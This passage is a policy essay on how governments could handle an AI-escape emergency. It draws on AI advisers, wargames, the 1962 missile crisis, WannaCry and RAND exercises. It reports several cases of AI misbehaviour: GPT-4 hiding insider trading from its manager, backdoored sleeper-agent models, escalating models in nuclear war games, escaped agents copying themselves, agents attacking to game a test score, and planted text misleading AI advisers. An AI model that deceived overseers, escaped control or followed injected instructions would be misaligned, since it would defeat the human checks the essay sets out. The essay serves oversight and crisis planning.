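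The persuasiveness of AI advisers matters more because the most persuasive advice may not be the most accurate. In an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make their claims less accurate.

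People also defer to machines that make no argument. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students did a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it, although accurate gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong.

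Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew a lot. Many officials use chatbots every day without studying how they fail, so they may well belong to the middle group.

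### AI models in simulated wars

Experiments in which AI models play national leaders give some idea of the advice they might offer. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most extreme model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

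The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to simulated teams run by language models. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with details of the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change what the players did, so the model was a poor guide to how a particular opponent might behave.

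Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) used newer ones: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced its own move and then privately chose its actual move, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

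| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

The 14% for GPT-5.2 represents two games. In both games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move, and a random accident turned it into all-out war. Payne had included these accidents, which sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game.

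In more than 600 moves, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did about 7% of the time. Kennedy ended the 1962 Cuban missile crisis partly by making a concession, agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. Without a deadline, it rarely reached tactical nuclear use and lost every game, but with one it reached tactical nuclear use every time. Officials on the Friday call would have until Monday, and they would presumably tell their AI adviser about that deadline.

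Payne's experiment is a limited guide to AI advice. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. People did not play the same games, so nobody knows how often they would have conceded. Every game also had a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. The models played leaders rather than advisers, and none of the three experiments measured what a human leader does after hearing an AI's recommendation.

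In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. A human adviser who admitted this doubt would usually go on to recommend caution, so the example is worrying for anyone who hopes to judge an AI adviser by its modesty.

### The case for using AI advisers

AI advisers may also be better than people at some of what a government needs in a crisis. Forecasting is the easiest skill to measure. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, on the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing comparison, ForecastBench, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had an adjusted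 score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101. If the trend continued, models would catch up around November 2026, though the estimate ranged from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI can also make human forecasters better. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave AI assistants to some of their 991 participants, whose forecasts became about a quarter more accurate. An assistant instructed to be overconfident helped about as much as one with good instructions. People may have gained from discussing their reasoning, in which case an AI adviser could be useful even when its own estimates are poor.

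Forecasting questions, such as whether a price will rise by a certain date, usually resemble many earlier ones, and researchers soon learn the answers. The question "Did the model move the files in order to escape?" is more like the KGB's question about American intentions, so a good Brier score on prices and elections would be weak evidence that an adviser could answer it.

Speed is a stronger argument for using AI. At one minute each, reading the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would take about 1,170 hours, so 50 analysts working twelve-hour days would need almost two days to read them once. By then it would be Sunday evening, and the agents could have written another 70,000. OpenAI's investigators used AI for the same reason.

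A rule written beforehand, like the one that ended the flash crash, needs no adviser, but it can only pause trading or training. Finding the rented machines that hold the copies requires searching a very large amount of data, and AI will almost certainly do much of that work.

### When the adviser is related to the suspect

Governments have never had to take advice from the system they were investigating, or from a closely related one. The nearest human case is a spy who is asked to help find the source of a leak. In the late 1980s the FBI asked Robert Hanssen, one of its counterintelligence officers, to study who might be betraying its Soviet sources. Hanssen had betrayed some of them himself, and he gave the finished study to the KGB. The FBI arrested him only in 2001, after it paid a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice.

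The lesson of the Hanssen case is to keep a suspect away from the investigation. That lesson depended on Hanssen gaining from a wrong answer, and nobody on the Friday call would know whether the model might gain from one too. But the FBI could have asked other officers. In the Friday scenario there may be no other tool as good, and related models might already be summarizing documents at the White House, in the intelligence agencies and in allied governments.

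Bad advice from such a system could have three causes, and officials would need to look for each in a different way.

**Shared error** requires no motive. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so an adviser from the same model family as the suspect might overlook what the suspect's developers overlooked. It might also judge the suspect's work too generously. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that models grading summaries tended to give higher marks to those they had written. Physical evidence can expose shared error, as radar data exposed the false missile warning in 1979.

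An AI adviser's answers may be biased toward its developer's interests. A developer facing an order to halt would prefer its model to describe the incident as minor, and the developer can change the model's instructions quickly. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI, Grok's developer, said someone had changed the model's instructions without authorization. Officials can look for this kind of bias by asking who controls the adviser's instructions and whether those instructions have changed since the crisis began.

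Deliberate deception is the hardest problem to detect because the adviser would adapt to the checks. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio under pressure to make money. It usually traded on an illegal inside tip, and when it did, it usually hid the reason from its manager. An adviser that knew which claims officials could verify might tell the truth about all of them and lie only about the location of one copy of an AI model.

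### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask several vendors' models, as the NIST guidance recommends for companies investigating an incident. Suppose five advisers are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of them will be right 94% of the time, and if all five agree, the chance that they are right is 99.9%. Now suppose that half the time they all give the same answer because they learned from the same data. When all five agree, the chance that they are right falls to about 85%, only slightly better than the 80% from asking one.

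Different AI models are only partly independent advisers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Accurate models made especially similar errors, even across companies. Using several vendors protects better against one company's interest than against shared errors, though a rival's model could have the opposite bias. All the advisers might also read the same evidence, including files the escaped agents wrote. Text hidden in a document can act as an instruction to a language model, so one planted message might mislead every adviser.

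Officials could also have AI advisers argue opposing sides. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A minister who can't read the logs is in a similar position to the judges. Debate would not help much if neither side argued for the truth or if the logs were false.

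According to CNN, human verification worked in the case of the Chinese ship, but only just before the boarding. People can check only part of what an AI produces. Suppose an overnight briefing contains 200 factual claims, four of them false, and staff can check 40 by morning. If they pick the 40 at random, they have a 59% chance of finding at least one false claim and about a 0.1% chance of finding all four. They would do better to start with the few claims on which the decision depends, and to give those claims to people who have not seen the AI's conclusion. Every AI-generated claim would also need a label that stays with it when someone reformats the report.

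Another remedy is to choose an adviser before a crisis, test it, and freeze it on the government's own machines. Officials would know its usual mistakes, and its developer could not alter it during the emergency. Freezing also protects the adviser from picking up traits from other models through further training. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for owls, to another model trained on seemingly meaningless numbers the first model wrote. This worked when both models started from the same or closely matched base models. The government's adviser should therefore not be trained on the output of a suspect model with a similar origin.

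A frozen AI adviser keeps any flaw it already has. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The researchers created this flaw deliberately, but an adviser with a similar one could pass every test and fail only when a real crisis triggered it.

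It would also be out of date. If the government had frozen a leading model six months before the Friday call, that model would be about 16 months behind the company's, because the three weeks of self-improvement equaled more than ten months of progress at the ordinary pace. It could probably still sort logs and check dates, but it might not understand how the newer model had hidden something.

Officials could use the frozen adviser for general questions and ask the company's model only questions whose answers somebody else can check. For example, if it reports that a copy is running on a particular machine, the cloud company can look. But nobody can confirm by telephone that no copies remain, so the search should continue even if the model reports that there are none.

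## Two past crises put through the five tests

The four-step test works best on a case that officials know in detail, including the parts that went badly. People most often compare AI to the Cuban Missile Crisis. WannaCry, the ransomware worm of May 2017, is much less famous, but it resembles the Friday scenario more closely in several ways.

### Thirteen days in October

On Tuesday 16 October 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites, and at first he did too. The group, later known as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), met in secret while Kennedy kept up his public schedule. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. On Thursday he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and did not reveal that he knew about the missiles, according to a photo caption in Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969).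 Gromyko cabled Moscow that the situation was in general "completely satisfactory".

By then the advisers disagreed sharply. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had suggested a blockade. The military chiefs wanted a large air strike, and on Friday General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. ExComm's members split into groups, wrote out the case for each option and criticized each other's papers. On Saturday Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested offering to give up American missiles in Turkey, and several colleagues attacked him for it. Kennedy chose the blockade that day. On Sunday the general who would have led the air strike told him that it was not certain to destroy every missile.

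Kennedy called the blockade a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. It took effect on 24 October, and the Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back, but work on the missile sites continued. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote that he might remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot.

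Kennedy answered that evening with a formal letter accepting the terms of 26 October and through his brother Robert, the attorney general, who invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to his office to discuss Turkey. The fullest record of their talk is Dobrynin (1962), *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. By this account, Robert Kennedy said the president saw no great difficulty about removing the Jupiters but needed four or five months to do it, and could say nothing in public because that would split NATO. Robert Kennedy wanted an answer the next day but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles from Cuba, and the last Jupiters left Turkey the following April.

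### A record that misled for decades

The public heard about the letter but not the trade. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published Dobrynin's cable alongside later accounts. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no deal over Turkey, though he expects the missiles to be gone soon. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, edited the book, which appeared after Robert Kennedy's assassination. At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Sorensen admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" about the trade and that he had cut the passage. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that he and his colleagues had "denied in every forum that there was any deal".

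They also left little on paper. Dobrynin reported on 30 October that Robert Kennedy had returned a letter in which Khrushchev set out the arrangement, and had said the subject was better handled orally. Accounts differ on how many Americans knew. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that two or three people knew besides himself and his brother, while Sorensen said six and Bundy said nine.

Careful readers had reason to suspect the trade. Khrushchev's memoirs mentioned it in 1974, and the historian Barton Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, used declassified papers to show that Kennedy had privately made "a hedged promise" to withdraw the Jupiters. But a more appealing story was already circulating. An essay on the History News Network describes this traditional version, in which Robert Kennedy suggested accepting Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. Recordings of the meetings, however,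 show the president arguing, against most of his advisers, that he could hardly go to war over missiles in Turkey that he wanted to remove anyway.

For more than 25 years, the usual lesson of 1962 was that a president who stands firm will make his opponent back down. People credited the threat alone, but Khrushchev had received a threat and a concession together. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, whose commentary the National Security Archive reprints, think the combination succeeded where a threat alone might have failed. Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, was absent when Kennedy approved the message about Turkey. As far as historians know, nobody told him about it, so he probably made his decisions about Vietnam believing the public version.

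The cable is also an imperfect record. The published copy has a line and a half blanked out, and Khrushchev remembered Dobrynin reporting that Robert Kennedy feared a military coup, though Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said there was never any danger of one. Anyone drawing lessons from the AI incidents of 2026 has even less evidence, because the companies involved wrote many of the accounts and chose which records outsiders could see.

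### Five lessons from 1962

**Deliberate before acting.** Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within a day, it would have chosen something much more dangerous. He was probably right, since the group at first leaned toward an air strike. The delay depended on secrecy and on the threat growing slowly. Even so, by 20 October the CIA thought that eight missiles might already be ready to fire.

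The Friday call would have neither feature. Copies might already be spreading, and the company's staff would know about the missing files and might talk to reporters. Officials should therefore adapt the lesson by stopping whatever they can within hours, then using the rest of the weekend to compare options. They should not keep the matter secret for its own sake.

**Beginning with a step that can be undone.** The quarantine of Cuba covered only offensive weapons at first, and on 25 October the Navy let a Soviet tanker through. Kennedy could have tightened the quarantine by adding fuel to the list, or lifted it with a phone call. He could still order the air strike. The lesson depended on that option, because a mild first step is safe only if stronger steps remain available afterward.

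The condition holds for a halt in training, since a company can restart the work on Tuesday. It may not hold for the copies, because officials who begin by asking questions could find on Sunday that there are too many machines to search. A cloud company can suspend a rented machine and save its contents. This stops any copy on it from running, preserves the evidence and does little damage if the files turn out to be harmless. That is a better first step than wiping the machines, and a much better one than cutting off a region's network. The lesson from 1962 is worth keeping, and it is more valuable here because officials would be less sure of their facts.

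Even a mild step can carry risks nobody has thought of. To enforce the quarantine, American ships dropped small practice charges to make Soviet submarines surface, not knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. According to one officer aboard B-59, its captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before others calmed him. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing it.

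**Seek dissent.** Kennedy's advisers disagreed usefully because they had different jobs and different sources of information. The Air Force knew what bombing could do, the diplomats knew what NATO would tolerate, and Kennedy could weigh one view against another. Stevenson lost the argument, but Kennedy still learned from him, and the final settlement included a version of his idea about Turkey.

In the Friday scenario, most of the advice the president hears might trace back to one source. The company's engineers, the officials they had briefed and the AI systems that had summarized the company's logs could all agree, but the president would have heard one account several times. The lesson should be adapted so that the president consults somebody with separate evidence, which may mean a cloud company's engineers or a rival laboratory rather than another cabinet secretary.

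**Verify with your own intelligence.** Gromyko had assured Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but Kennedy had photographs proving otherwise and kept receiving new ones. The Office of the Historian's *October 27, 1962* lists the seventh supplement to an evaluation of the missiles by three American intelligence bodies. Verification worked because missile sites are large, stay in one place and are visible from the air.

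The photographs missed almost everything that was not large and fixed. The CIA thought there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000. GZH's *Como o mundo quase acabou em 13 dias* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, reports that McNamara learned at a 1992 conference in Havana that the Soviets had got 162 nuclear weapons onto the island, including short-range ones meant for use against an invasion. He said afterward that an invasion would have led to nuclear war with 99% probability, though that figure is a guess. The column also says local commanders had limited authority to fire the weapons, but during the crisis Moscow told its commander not to use them without permission. Still, the generals recommending an invasion did not know about the short-range warheads.

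Encrypted files on a rented computer are much more like those warheads than like a missile site. The aim of the lesson still applies, but a government would have to arrange its own access to companies' logs before the crisis, as the United States built its spy planes before it needed them over Cuba.

**Leave the adversary a way out.** Khrushchev could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba from invasion and got the Jupiters removed. The lesson depended on an opponent who wanted a way out and whose forces would obey him if he took it. The shooting down of the spy plane shows that the second condition was shaky even in 1962. Officials can't count on either condition with an escaped AI that has many copies, so they should apply the lesson only to the people around the AI. Beijing would need an explanation it could accept without seeming foolish at home. The company would need to know that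 calling on Friday would hurt it less than calling on Monday.

An AI adviser might be slow to suggest any of this. In Payne's nuclear war games, the models never made a concession. Dnevnik.hr's *Britanska studija pokazuje da umjetna inteligencija bira nuklearnu eskalaciju*, a Croatian report on the study, adds that the models may treat backing down as ruinous to their reputation. Kennedy protected his reputation by making his concession in secret.

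### The "Bay of Bots"

*Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kennedy, 2026), published in September 2026 by the British broadcaster Channel 4 News, shows how the test works on somebody else's argument. Zilan Qian, of the research group GovAI, told Siobhan Kennedy that the United States and China need a channel on which each can persuade the other that a break-in was the work of an AI agent acting alone and not an attack. American and Chinese officials had discussed some form of notification system.

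Stated as an instruction, the lesson is "set up a direct line before the incident". The 1962 Cuban missile crisis gives it good support. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and Robert Kennedy ended his meeting with Dobrynin by giving him the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. The two governments agreed on a permanent hotline in June 1963. Digitalic's Italian article *Trump, Xi e il telefono rosso dell'AI* also presents that hotline as the precedent for an AI channel. Slow messages would still do harm today, so that part of the lesson holds.

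But the 1962 settlement also depended on each side being able to check what the other told it. When Soviet ships carried the missiles home, their crews uncovered them on deck so that American planes could count them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing described the difficulty with AI in a question to Siobhan Kennedy: "Is it really something wrong with the AI model or some deliberate action?" A phone call alone could not settle this. An American official who called Beijing about an escaped agent would need to send evidence with the apology, such as the agent's logs or the digital fingerprints of its files, and would need a Chinese engineer who could make sense of it. The lesson should be adapted, and the evidence is harder to arrange than the channel. Axios reported on 25 September that Washington had announced an AI-incident channel after President Trump met Xi Jinping, but the announcement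 alone does not show what the two sides would send over it.

### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry broke into Windows computers through a flaw that the NSA had discovered and kept secret for its own use. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it. On Friday 12 May, the worm began spreading from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. The ransom was $300 in bitcoin per computer.

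The researcher who stopped it was Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old Briton on vacation from his job at an American security company. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a long, nonsensical web address that nobody owned, and he bought it for about $11 so that he could track infections. He did not know that every copy tried the address first and quit if it got an answer, so he stopped most of the spread by accident, about seven hours after the first infections. Whoever wrote the worm may have meant the check to detect researchers, whose test machines often answer every address a program tries. Over the next few days, people flooded the address with junk traffic to knock it offline, which would have let the worm spread again, and his company had to defend it.

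The National Audit Office found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital groups in England. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 escaped infection but still lost services, in some cases because they had disconnected themselves as a precaution. Nearly 600 doctors' practices were also infected. The auditors confirmed that hospitals canceled almost 7,000 appointments, and the total was perhaps 19,000. Five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. With email down, staff used telephones and WhatsApp.

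Researchers pointed to North Korea within days because some of the code matched earlier North Korean attacks. The American and British governments publicly blamed North Korea in December, about 220 days after the attack, and North Korea denied it. Before that accusation, Vladimir Putin, whose interior ministry had lost about 1,000 computers to the worm, said that American intelligence services were its original source. He was right that the tool came from them, and he did not claim that they had launched the attack. This is close to the misunderstanding that Zilan Qian feared, and things probably stayed calm because the worm had obviously hit countries around the world, including America's allies.

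The first claimed difference is that governments have no playbook for an AI emergency. Britain was in a similar position in 2017, because nobody had rehearsed its plan with the hospitals. Microsoft and private security researchers held most of the useful knowledge. The worm spread faster than any government could make decisions, and nobody could bargain with it. The 1962 crisis resembled an AI emergency only on the first of these points, the missing playbook.

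WannaCry falls short as a comparison because the worm's abilities were limited. Its copies were nearly identical, and none could detect that Hutchins had bought the address. Researchers could read the whole program in an afternoon and be sure what it would do next. Its abilities did not grow, and officials were not relying on AI to tell them what was happening. A government could also save its hospitals without deciding anything about North Korea, whereas officials on the Friday call would have to decide at once what to tell Beijing.

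Three lessons from WannaCry are still worth testing.

- **Contain it before you know who did it.** Installing Microsoft's repair and disconnecting machines worked regardless of the attacker. The same is true of suspending rented computers, so officials should keep this lesson.
- **Let outsiders help, and publish what they find.** Hutchins had no official role, and the FBI arrested him three months later over malware he had written when he was younger, so a government that vetted its helpers might have rejected him. Publishing was safe because the worm could not read. An escaped AI might, so the help is still welcome but the findings should go first to the people who can use them.
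- **Fix known flaws early.** Any hospital that had installed the March repair was safe. An AI that could find new flaws would make this less complete a defense, but it would still have fewer ways in.

WannaCry's kill switch worked in 2017 because every copy of the worm contained it. People may also conclude from WannaCry that dangerous software should have a kill switch, and Biddle mentions a proposed law that would require one for AI systems. Such a law could put one in a company's own data centers, but anyone who ran stolen weights on other software could leave it out.

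### The verdicts

The table shows how each of the five differences affects each lesson, assuming a takeoff as fast as the one in the Friday scenario. "Weaker" means the difference removes some of the lesson's support, "stronger" means it gives officials more reason to follow the lesson, and a dash means it matters little. The entries are judgments, and those in the third column apply less if progress is slower.

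| Lesson | No playbook | Firms hold the knowledge | Capability changes in days | Adversary may be a system | Advisers may be AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1962:** Deliberate in secret for days | Stronger | Weaker | Reversed | Weaker | – | Adapt: halt first, deliberate for two days, drop the secrecy |
| **1962:** Begin with a step that can be undone | Stronger | – | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | Keep |
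| **1962:** Seek dissent | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker | – | Weaker | Adapt: ask people with separate evidence |
| **1962:** Verify with your own intelligence | – | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger | Adapt: arrange access beforehand |
| **1962:** Leave the adversary a way out | – | – | Weaker | Support lost | Weaker | Drop for the AI, keep for governments and the company |
| **2017:** Contain before you know who did it | Stronger | – | Stronger | Stronger | – | Keep |
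| **2017:** Let outsiders help and publish findings | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Reversed for publishing | – | Adapt: share findings privately first |
| **2017:** Fix known flaws early | Stronger | – | Weaker | Weaker | – | Keep |

The lessons of 1962 carry over to an AI takeoff less well than those of 2017, mainly because they depended on having time and on an opponent who could give orders. The lack of a playbook, which people usually mention first, weakens the comparison least. It mostly gives officials more reason to do what their predecessors did anyway in the better-run crises.

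### How the differences compound

Reading the table one cell at a time makes the government's position in an AI takeoff emergency look better than it would be, because each difference makes the others harder to deal with. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy's advantages reinforced each other. The photographs gave him time because he could watch the missile sites while he thought. That time let his advisers argue, and their argument showed him what to ask the Air Force. Without the photographs, he would probably have lost the other advantages too.

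In the Friday scenario, the loss starts with the deadline. Officials have until Monday, which is too soon to bring in outside scientists, a step that took 22 days in the Gulf of Mexico. They therefore depend on the company. The company's logs are too long for anyone to read in a weekend, so it uses AI to read them, and its best AI is the model under suspicion. Outside scientists might have judged that model's answers, but there is no time to bring them in. The lack of a government plan does the most harm here, because a plan might have arranged for such scientists in advance.

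Some invented numbers show how the losses build up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's account of where the files went is wrong in some important way, and that three independent checks could find the mistake. Outside experts would catch it 70% of the time, government staff 50% and an AI system reading the logs 60%. With two weeks to use all three, the chance of an undetected mistake is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 1%. With only a weekend, there is no time to use the experts, and the chance rises to 4%. If the AI system is also the suspect model, its answer has to be ignored and the chance rises to 10%. Without experts to tell them where to look, the staff may also catch only a quarter of mistakes, which raises it to 15%. Each loss multiplies the risk by about three at most, but together they multiply it by about twelve.

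Pressure to decide quickly can come from habit as well as from the threat. Ynet reports that the Pentagon's "AI Acceleration Strategy" of January 2026 aims to give AI to about three million military and civilian staff, partly to speed up military decisions. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that present-day AI could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information during a crisis. Its argument is about nuclear war, but too much information is also a problem in an AI takeoff emergency, because a president who gets 40 well-written pages at midnight is less likely to notice that they all rest on one company's logs.

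Officials could still look for evidence that comes from neither the company nor its model. The foreign cloud companies in the scenario keep their own records of which machines customers rented, when each machine started, how much computing it did and where it sent data. Those records would not show what the encrypted files contained or why the agents had moved them, and agents might have rented other machines under false names. But a technician at a cloud company could see from the records on Friday night that a machine had been idle since Thursday, and an idle machine would almost certainly not be running a copy of the model.

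## What exercises can supply where history cannot

No past crisis can show whether officials would think to ask a foreign cloud company for those records on a Friday night. A government could find out by putting a dozen officials in a room, telling them about the call and noting what they asked for. Armies have rehearsed wars this way for two centuries, and governments, researchers and AI companies now rehearse AI emergencies too.

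Exercises are one of several substitutes for precedent, and each is good evidence for some things and poor evidence for others.

| Substitute | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, such as the Hugging Face attack | How some real AI agents behave | How often it will happen, or how a cabinet would respond |
| Drills with real staff and real procedures | Whether a plan works as written | Emergencies the plan does not cover |
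| Tabletop exercises | What officials ask for and find missing | What an AI would do, or how likely the crisis is |
| Games in which AI models play leaders | How those models play | How people would choose |
| Forecasts and mathematical models | What follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |

A government has to wait for a near miss, but it can hold a drill or a tabletop exercise whenever it likes.

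### How a Day After exercise works

RAND developed its "Day After" method for studies of nuclear proliferation. As RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes, it then used the method for a crisis over attacks on information systems, with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry as players. It now runs a version about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Robot Insurgency, described earlier, is one of its scenarios. Smith and colleagues explain the steps:

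1. The organizers invite ten to 16 people, who do not have to prepare. As in Robot Insurgency, the players usually take the parts of cabinet-level officials. They speak for their assigned office but need not imitate anyone who has held it.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis in a world otherwise like today's. They ask questions, discuss goals and options, and recommend a course to the president.
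3. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they recommend again.
4. The facilitator asks them to judge their first advice by what they now know. Some groups also work backward to what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or soften it.
5. Notetakers record the judgments on which the discussion turned and the capabilities and playbooks the players wanted, including those they only implied. Analysts then compare the notes from every run of the scenario and publish a short report.

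The exercise takes only two hours, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 person-hours of play, or about 13 people per run. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, there have now been hundreds of runs.

Each individual report draws on far fewer runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten groups, with 119 participants, who played a scenario in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six groups. In its scenario, which comes closest to the start of a takeoff, China announces a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks Washington for help.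 Players wanted a credible way to check the technical claims, as officials on the Friday call would.

### The Societal Warfare games

Seven groups played RAND's Societal Warfare scenario between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure.

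RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were mixed together. The Robot Insurgency players had the same trouble when the culprit was an AI, so the need for fast attribution is not limited to one scenario. Players also doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. They thought American allies lacked ways to identify an attacker and respond together, and that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. In the Friday scenario, if a crowd gathered at the company's data center on Saturday, local police would have to deal with it, and nobody on the call would have told them why it was there.

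RAND recommends, among other things, faster attribution, clearer legal authority, a designated lead for campaigns that cross state lines, and partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. These recommendations follow reasonably well from what the players lacked. The game gives weaker support for the report's claim that the Chinese messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. That may be true, but none of the players were targets of a campaign, so the game shows only what they believed about the public. A survey would be better evidence.

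### Playing the AI

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs exercises in which a person plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played that role in one exercise and describes it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The dozen players included a president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everybody working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, which made it not evil but willing to put its own survival above what was right for humanity.

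An opponent who makes choices can upset the other players' plans in ways a fixed script cannot. But Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that a real one would probably plan better. It might also pursue goals that a human player would not think of. In July 2026, hundreds of agents attacked a company mainly to learn how a program would score their test, a goal that a person trying to win a game would be unlikely to think of.

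The pace of the exercise is not evidence of how fast a takeoff would be either. The project drew on wargames when it wrote *AI 2027*, then used that forecast to set the speed of later exercises. If the players run out of time, that still shows what a fast takeoff might do to a government.

### Drills and company planning

In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ran a four-hour exercise with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that they worked through a cyberattack involving an AI system, looking for gaps in how they shared information and in their response plans. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a playbook in January 2025.

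Many of these participants would have jobs to do in a real incident. If two of them discovered that neither knew whom to call at the other's organization, that gap was real even though the scenario was scripted. But the exercise covered only incidents that threaten the security of an AI system or of the systems and data connected to it. It did not cover how to respond to a model that improves every six days.

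AI companies hold their own exercises. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her it would come within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios that it does not treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

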